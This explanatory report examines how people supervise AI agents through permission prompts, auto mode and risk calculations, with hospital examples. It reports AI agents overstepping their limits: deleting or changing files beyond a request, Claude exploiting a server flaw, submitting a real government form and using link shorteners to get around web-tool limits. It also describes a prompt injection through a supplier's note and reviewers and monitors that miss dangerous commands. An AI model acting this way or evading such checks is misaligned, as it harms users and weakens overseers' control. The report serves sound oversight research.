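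The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent's language model picks an action, perhaps reading a file or running a command. The software around the model checks the action against its rules, then carries it out, refuses it, or shows a permission prompt. It passes the result back to the model, which picks the next action. A long task can involve hundreds of these rounds, and the agent usually works with the developer's own access rights.

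A developer can usually approve an action once, approve that kind of action for the rest of the session or longer, or approve everything in advance, which turns the prompts off. Developers often call this last option "YOLO mode".

Approving a kind of action can grant more than the user intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a permission prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense script to check whether the file existed, edit it and then search it. One option was to approve and not be asked again about the editing command. Choosing it would also have let the agent use that command on other files without asking.

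Products also differ in when they prompt for permission. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot prompted for permission before using their built-in tools to change project files, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not.

Anthropic has since moved away from permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. In this mode, a separate automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic justified the change with data on how people respond to prompts.

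### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%, so the share of prompts that users refuse has fallen by more than half. Users may be paying less attention, or newer models may be making fewer bad requests.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they are willing to refuse when they have something worth reading. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another way to build the program, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

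A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. 62% of users have at some point either turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

Users seem more likely to approve everything automatically as they gain experience. The news site The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which can be a sensible way to supervise as long as they keep paying attention.

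### A test with planted dangerous commands

Approval rates can't show whether people would notice a dangerous request. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

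| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

In this experiment, auto mode alone would have missed 116 commands, and adding human reviewers would have reduced that number only to 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have reached 50 sooner, and they may have been careless from the start.

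The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic also benefits commercially if users let its agents run for longer. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful in real work to have a good record.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

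The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven, so that advice seems sound only if reviewers see far fewer requests and have time to read them.

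An administrator could repeat the experiment with little effort. For example, a hospital that requires staff to approve its assistant's messages could occasionally show them a harmless test request with an obvious fault, such as a message addressed to the wrong patient, and count how many people refuse it. That count would be much more informative than the approval rate.

### How developers describe their own habits

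Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

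These answers probably make developers look more careful than they are. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Nobody checked the answers against what respondents did.

In interviews, developers described how they came to ignore permission requests. One worried about them at first, then noticed that they were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read none of the requests.

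Developers scrutinize some requests more than others, however. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only access. Read-only access can still cause harm, since an agent that has read a password can leak it, and 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

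Approving an agent's access also doesn't limit it to the requested task. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects as well. A hospital assistant with permission to message a clinic's patients could make the same mistake when a nurse asks it to contact only those with appointments tomorrow.

### When agents damage files

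Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. In 158 of the reports, the agent had caused confirmed harm. Another 49 were demonstrations of attacks, and 83 described weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm.

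The researchers developed their categories by classifying 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then classified all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work. They found that user review contributed to 105 of the problems. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. At least six reports involved both.

Even a user who carefully reads a short permission prompt may not learn what they are approving. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't display.

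Among the reports where it was clear whether the user could recover what was lost, 40% involved losses that were at least partly irreversible, such as personal documents with no backup.

The incident reports can't be used to measure how much riskier it is to turn permission prompts off. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of them, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. If those figures were comparable, sessions without prompts would account for only slightly more than their share of the reports. They aren't comparable, because the reports cover 13 products over an earlier period, and some people who lost files may not have mentioned that they had turned prompts off.

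Better permission prompts would also not remove the other causes. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 problems, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring an instruction, and the software around it contributed to 218. Many of the software's rules checked a command's wording, although a different command could have the same effect.

### How permission prompts compare with hospital alerts

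Developers approve permission prompts about as readily as hospital prescribers dismiss the alerts they override most often. Volume, habit and poor presentation contribute to both. A coding agent may show a one-word edit and a dangerous deletion as similar blocks of code, much as Bayview's drug warnings looked identical.

Most permission prompts concern routine actions that users should approve, so a 97% approval rate is less alarming than a 97% override rate would be. It is more worrying that testers approved 86.4% of obviously dangerous commands.

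Agents also work much faster than prescribers. A doctor can write only so many orders in an hour, which limits the number of alerts, but an agent can produce requests for as long as somebody keeps approving them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users must do their own work while supervising the agent, and that relying on automation gradually weakens the skills they need to supervise it. It is a position paper that draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, but its concern about skills is plausible for a doctor who goes years without writing an order unaided.

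Approvers also have to judge an action they did not plan, and the prompt may not include the note or test result that led to it. A drug interaction alert connects the new order with an earlier one, but a typical permission prompt shows only the next step, even when the danger comes from something the agent did ten steps earlier.

### Asking only about serious actions

The obvious remedy is to reserve prompts for actions that are serious or hard to reverse. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also state whether the user can undo an action, and require extra confirmation if it can't be undone. They warn against software that learns from past approvals, since users may have clicked "allow" repeatedly only because they were tired.

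Auto mode is the largest test of asking users for permission less often. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, so it rarely interrupted people. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Often the check correctly identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

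Vague instructions cause some of these cases. One user told Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer system. Claude picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's. A doctor creates the same risk by telling an assistant to cancel a patient's scan when the patient has two booked.

Salerno and colleagues describe a test in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. People who wrote their own rules about consequences in advance stopped fewer excessive actions than people who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. These people had chosen "ask me" for most of their rules, so they still got prompts, and they approved most of the excessive actions.

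A hospital could easily repeat this mistake. A committee that cannot agree on whether an assistant may change appointments may compromise on "ask the user", which leaves the decision to whoever is on shift. The committee should set the rule itself where it can and keep prompts for cases that depend on something the user knows about the patient.

A hospital's vendor may also have reduced the prompts itself. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, and that it would email Enterprise plan administrators before making auto mode the default for them. In Claude Code, administrators can lock the mode for everyone or turn auto mode off.

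### Describing consequences instead of commands

Prompts can also describe what an action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a conventional prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The paper's version of the prompt adds that the file was built from the raw invoices, and repeats the user's original instruction above the request.

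They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
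| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After adjustment, the rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Neither version worked especially well when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

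The better prompt also takes twice as long as the short one. A hundred requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27, and few nurses could spare that much time. The better prompt would be practical for a handful of serious actions a day, so a hospital would have to reduce the number of prompts before adopting it.

Reviewing requests would also be harder in real work than in the test. Half of the test requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert, and reviewing was their only task. The software must also work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test, the system behind the prompts detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would see no warning about the ones it missed.

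A useful permission prompt from a hospital's AI assistant might show that an attachment names 40 patients, only one of whom the receiving clinic treats. A clerk could judge in seconds whether to send it, without knowing how the assistant made the file.

### Reviewing plans and finished work

Another option is to review a plan for the whole job instead of each step. A plan is short, comes before any damage, and gives the reviewer a reason to think about the goal. Claude Code users readily reject plans, which is encouraging, but no study described here has tested whether people catch a dangerous plan planted among the others.

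An agent may also depart from a good plan if it meets an obstacle halfway. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Checking at intermediate points could help. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, although this doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

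Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that lets users review an agent's finished work before it takes effect. It holds the agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can see what each command changed and reverse its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so it left them for the user to find. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted users less.

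This would suit some hospital work. An assistant could prepare a day's appointment letters and hold them in an outbox until a clerk has checked them. But urgent orders can't wait for an end-of-day review. Holding changes also does nothing about information the assistant has already read or sent, so YoloFS still prompts for permission before an agent opens sensitive files. A clerk with 200 letters to check may start approving them unread, so batches have to be small enough to review properly.

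### Anthropic suspends live internet access

Sometimes an organization decides that neither permission prompts nor monitoring is enough and withdraws the capability. Anthropic did this in October 2026 with its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Like hospital staff, agents sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping.

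Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

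Anthropic had tried a narrower measure first. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automated check for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the check detected an attempt, it blocked the action, ended the task and alerted a person. A check like this doesn't cover a model that is deliberately given internet access and submits the wrong form.

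The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a similar change and no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a simulated hacking exercise, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the institute had asked the model to hack and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

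Both organizations removed one capability in one setting and kept the rest of the model in use. The decision was easier for them than it would be for a hospital, because a delayed test harms nobody directly, while patients on a ward would still be waiting for drugs if the assistant could no longer order them. Testing without the live internet also has a drawback, since a model may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one.

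Many of these incidents happened during testing, when an organization might assume that nothing real is at stake. Before a hospital tries out an assistant on invented patients, it should verify that the assistant cannot message real patients or reach the live ordering system. Anthropic, for example, found that its own test environments contained configuration mistakes that its models had used.

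## Calculating whether to allow, gate or disable a capability

A hospital that disables its assistant's ordering capability loses the benefits of that capability and may push staff toward other tools. The hospital can use a short calculation to weigh these drawbacks against the harm it avoids and to identify which facts the decision depends on.

### Three choices and seven inputs

The hospital can allow a capability without asking anyone, gate it with a permission prompt, or disable it. It should make the calculation for one intended use at a time, such as renewing repeat prescriptions. The inputs are:

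- **b**, the benefit of one use compared with doing the task by hand
- **p**, the chance that the assistant's action is harmful
- **L**, the loss if a harmful action goes through
- **k**, the cost of one permission prompt, mostly the reviewer's time
- **d**, the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches
- **s**, the share of use that moves to unapproved tools if the hospital disables the capability
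- **q**, the chance of harm from each use of those tools

The average value of each choice, per use, is:

Allow = b − pL

Gate = b − k − p(1 − d)L

Disable = s(b − qL)

Gating burdens the hospital with a prompt each time the capability is used, but only the harmful actions that the reviewer misses cause a loss. Disabling has a value of zero if everyone goes back to working by hand. If some staff switch to an unapproved tool, the hospital keeps the benefit of that use but takes on the tool's risk.

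The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each use saves $5 of staff time, a harmful action costs $10,000, and a prompt costs $1. The assistant's action is harmful once in 1,000 uses, and an unapproved tool's action is harmful three times in 1,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Value per use |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 5 − 10 | −$5 |
| Gate, reviewer catches 80% | 5 − 1 − 2 | $2 |
| Gate, reviewer catches 30% | 5 − 1 − 7 | −$3 |
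| Disable, nobody switches tools | 0 × (5 − 30) | $0 |
| Disable, a fifth of use moves | 0.2 × (5 − 30) | −$5 |

Gating is the best choice if the reviewer is careful, but disabling is better if the reviewer is careless and staff don't switch tools. If the reviewer is careless and a fifth of use moves to other tools, every choice loses money and gating loses least. The hospital should then try to change one of the inputs, perhaps by writing clearer prompts or offering an approved tool that only drafts.

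*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should check a figure if checking prevents more expected loss than it costs, or pdL > k in the symbols above. The rule does not cover switching the software off, so it needs no term for staff who go elsewhere.

A hospital does need that term, because without it disabling a capability appears to have no downside. People interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, doubted that strict blocking could end unapproved use. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) calculate that a ban alone barely changes risk. But their model assumes that a ban adds no technical controls and that only technical controls reduce risk, so this result follows directly from their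 assumptions.

### Where the best choice changes

In the invented example, gating is better than allowing if the reviewer catches more than 10% of harmful actions, because the harm prevented is then worth more than the $1 cost of the prompt. If nobody switches to another tool when the capability is disabled, gating is better than disabling only if the reviewer catches more than 60%. Each percentage point of use that moves to other tools makes disabling 25 cents worse, so with a reviewer who catches 30%, gating becomes better than disabling once 12% of use has moved.

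The best choice also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The table keeps the other numbers the same and assumes that nobody switches tools.

| Harmful actions caught | Allow if harm is rarer than | Gate if harm is between | Disable if harm is more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| 30% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 1,750 |
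| 20% or less | 1 in 2,000 | Never | 1 in 2,000 |

Gating makes sense over a wider range when reviewers catch more dangerous actions. It can be the best choice only if d, the share they catch, is greater than k/b, which is 20% here because a prompt cancels a fifth of the benefit. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so with reviewers like them this hospital should either allow the capability without gating or disable it.

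All of these figures assume that people make no harmful mistakes when they do the task by hand. A hospital that counts only the assistant's errors will disable too many capabilities. Suppose clinicians make such a mistake 8 times in 10,000, at the same cost per mistake. Their mistakes then cost an average of $8 per task, only $2 less than the assistant's $10. Allowing the capability becomes worth $3 more per task than disabling it, instead of $5 less.

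### Why reviewers catch less as prompts multiply

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who answers 50 prompts a shift will see a harmful one about every 20 shifts. Approving without reading is faster and almost always correct, so the reviewer gets used to approving and has little practice at spotting harmful actions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what this could do to safety. An automated check gave each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score, and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was:

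r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching a problem then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

Turan varied the threshold to find how many actions the check should send to the reviewer.

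| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer saw every action, the automated check let none through on its own, but the reviewer was tired for most of the list. Sending the reviewer fewer actions meant the check wrongly allowed some dangerous ones, but still cut the total from 57% to 42% at a capacity of 25.

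The simulation illustrates an argument about reviewer fatigue but does not measure fatigue. Turan chose the formula for how reviewers tire, and under that formula a reviewer will always do worse beyond some number of reviews. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, and one author labeled them all. Three AI-simulated reviewers who labeled the same actions agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52). Turan counted 83 actions as dangerous, but 52 of those only needed somebody's approval, so a tired reviewer who approved them may sometimes have been right.

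The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is also too generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session. But Turan is too pessimistic in assuming that a reviewer never recovers, because a real one can take a break. A hospital should not treat 25 reviews as a safe limit.

The formula still helps show how prompts for different capabilities affect each other. The table applies it to the invented example with a capacity of 25, and assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly through the shift.

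| Reviews in a shift | Average share of harmful actions caught | Value of gating per use |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | $4.00 |
| 50 | 87% | $2.70 |
| 75 | 67% | $0.75 |
| 100 | 56% | −$0.44 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 drug orders a shift, and the hospital adds 50 prompts about renaming files. The reviewer now misses more dangerous orders, so the value of gating each order falls from $2.70 to −$0.44. This loss is part of the cost of the file-renaming prompts. A hospital that decides on each capability separately will overlook it and add too many prompts.

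However, fewer prompts do not guarantee better reviewing. In the test of self-written rules described earlier (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), the rule-writers did about 20 percentage points worse than people who approved every action, even though they saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Both prompt counts are low enough that fatigue may have had little effect.

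### Which inputs a hospital can measure

| Input | How to estimate it | How far to trust the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (b) | Time the task with and without the assistant | Good for time, weaker for quality |
| Prompt cost (k) | Log how long reviewers take to answer | Good |
| Share caught (d) | Plant harmless test requests with obvious faults | Good, with enough tests |
| Chance of harm (p) | Have experts check a sample of actions | Poor when harm is rare |
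| Loss (L) | Use past incidents and expert judgment | Partly a value judgment |
| Share that moves (s) | Survey staff before and after a restriction | A guess until the hospital tries it |
| Outside risk (q) | Test outside tools on invented cases | Mostly a guess |

Measuring d takes more than a handful of planted requests. If reviewers catch 8 of 10, the plausible range for d is 44% to 97%, which includes 60%, the threshold between disabling and gating in the example. If they catch 40 of 50, the range is 66% to 90%, entirely above the threshold, so the hospital can gate with more confidence.

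The hospital should also count the harmless requests that reviewers refuse, because each refusal may lose the benefit of that use. The most informative prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested would raise the value of gating in the example from −$1.50 to $0.58, even at twice the cost per prompt. But volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests when they saw this prompt, and losing the benefit of those requests would cost another $0.71 per use.

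The chance of harm is much harder to measure. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, an organization needs about 2,995 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. In the invented example, allowing the capability is worthwhile only if the rate of harm is below 1 in 2,000, and showing that would take about 6,000 cases without harm. A pilot of 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of producing no harm even if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Similar cases also provide less evidence than varied ones, so 6,000 orders from one ward would not be enough for the whole hospital.

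The chance of harm also grows with the length of the task. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) calculates it as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, a 20-step task has a chance of about 2%. A hospital that tests an assistant on short tasks will underestimate the risk of long ones.

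Surveys of unapproved AI use do not measure s, the share of work that would move to unapproved tools after a particular restriction. They mostly count people who have used such tools.

When an input is a guess, the hospital can try several values and see whether the best choice changes. Suppose the reviewer catches 30% of harmful actions and 20% of use would move to unapproved tools. Gating is then better than disabling only if those tools cause harm more than twice in 1,000 uses. The decision depends on a rate that nobody has measured, and the hospital should say so when it records its reasons.

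A small change in one estimate can greatly change the result. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deploying AI agents under different assumptions about human review. When it lowered the assumed success rate of review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 80%, 311 of the policies could meet their reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

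### Calculating each use separately

"Placing orders" is too broad for a single calculation. Suppose half of an assistant's orders are vitamin refills, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of a $2,000 loss, and half are anticoagulants, each with an 18 in 10,000 chance of an $18,000 loss. The average chance is 1 in 1,000 and the average loss is $10,000, as in the main example. If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, gating every order looks best based on these averages.

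Calculating the two uses separately gives a different answer. Refills lose only $0.40 per use on average, so the hospital should allow them without a prompt. Anticoagulant orders lose $32.40, and gating them still leaves a value of −$2.48, so the hospital should disable them if staff won't switch tools. This policy makes the two uses worth $2.30 on average, compared with $0.72 if the hospital gates both, and it frees the reviewer's attention for other things.

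Multiplying the averages also understates the expected loss, giving $10 instead of the true $16.40, because the more error-prone orders are also the more costly ones. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, found the same effect in a simulation where a single attack could make harmful actions more likely, more widespread and harder to reverse. The true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Their numbers are illustrative, so a hospital can't use 2.1 as a correction factor.

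In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) also calculate risk by customer, task and sequence of actions, because the same action can be harmless in a test environment and very expensive in a live one. For each case, they compare allowing the action, having a person review it, running it in isolation, and stopping it, then choose the option with the lowest total of expected loss and control cost. A hospital can use this approach only if its software can distinguish the cases, for example by having separate tools for refills and new prescriptions.

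### Rare losses that nobody can undo

A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of losing $10 million are equally bad if judged by average loss, which is $10 per use for both. A hospital that used the capability 1,000 times a year would have the smaller loss about once a year and could budget for it. It would probably never have the larger loss, but if it did, that one loss could close a department.

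One response is to add a penalty for the worst outcomes. Xu and colleagues measure these by the average of the worst 5% of losses. In their test on 1,000 real coding sessions, choosing controls case by case reduced that average by 72%. They had to assign the dollar losses by rule because there is no history of insurance claims for AI agents yet.

This charge depends on the period a hospital chooses. For a single use, the worst 5% of outcomes average $200 for both of the risks above, so a hospital that looks only at single uses would miss the difference between them. Over a year of 1,000 uses, the worst 5% of outcomes average about $35,000 for the smaller loss and $200,000 for the larger.

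Some losses should not be measured in dollars. For example, a hospital cannot make a leaked psychiatric record private again. Nagaraj and Lee therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. They prove that if an irreversible action could cause losses above the limit, no amount of review or rollback will satisfy that limit. The organization then has to make the action unavailable to the agent or send it through a separate process with its own authorization.

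The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action, but reviewers can stop some if they are prompted before the action happens. The choice between gating and disabling therefore depends on how many they stop. Suppose a hospital will accept one irreversible harm in 10 million uses, and the assistant would cause one in a million without review. Gating meets the limit only if reviewers catch at least 90% of the harmful actions. If planted tests show that they catch fewer, the hospital should disable the capability, even if the average value of gating is positive.

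### Risk tiers instead of a calculation

Many organizations will not have the data for these calculations. They can instead sort actions into tiers by how much damage each could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small language models working as agents, uses four tiers for research purposes and does not offer them as a security standard.

| Tier | Kind of action | Examples |
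|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Searching a calendar |
| R1 | Makes a small, reversible change | Drafting an email without sending it, renaming one's own file |
| R2 | Affects outsiders, money or privacy | Emailing or sharing a file with someone outside |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently deleting a file, deleting emails in bulk |

The tier depends on the details of the request as well as the tool. Reading one patient's allergy list and exporting a whole ward's records may use the same search tool, but the export belongs in a higher tier.

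Other schemes use more factors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents on twelve, including how closely people supervise them and whether harm can build up across sessions. A longer list may help a committee notice a danger it had overlooked, but a total score can hide one very bad rating among eleven good ones.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends judging risk by factors such as the range of actions an agent can take, whether people can reverse them, and how independently it works. It advises organizations to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions or payments above a set amount, and acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale.

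Tiers don't require estimating p, which is the hardest number to measure before a tool has been in use for long. But they describe only what an action could do, and a hospital also needs to know how well its staff review it. If the hospital gates everything in R2 and R3, a busy clinic may produce more approval prompts than its staff can read. The tiers also don't account for staff who turn to outside tools when the hospital disables an R3 action.

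IMDA advises organizations to audit human oversight, including how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times can reveal approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the request. Override rates are as ambiguous as approval rates, so the hospital would still need planted requests.
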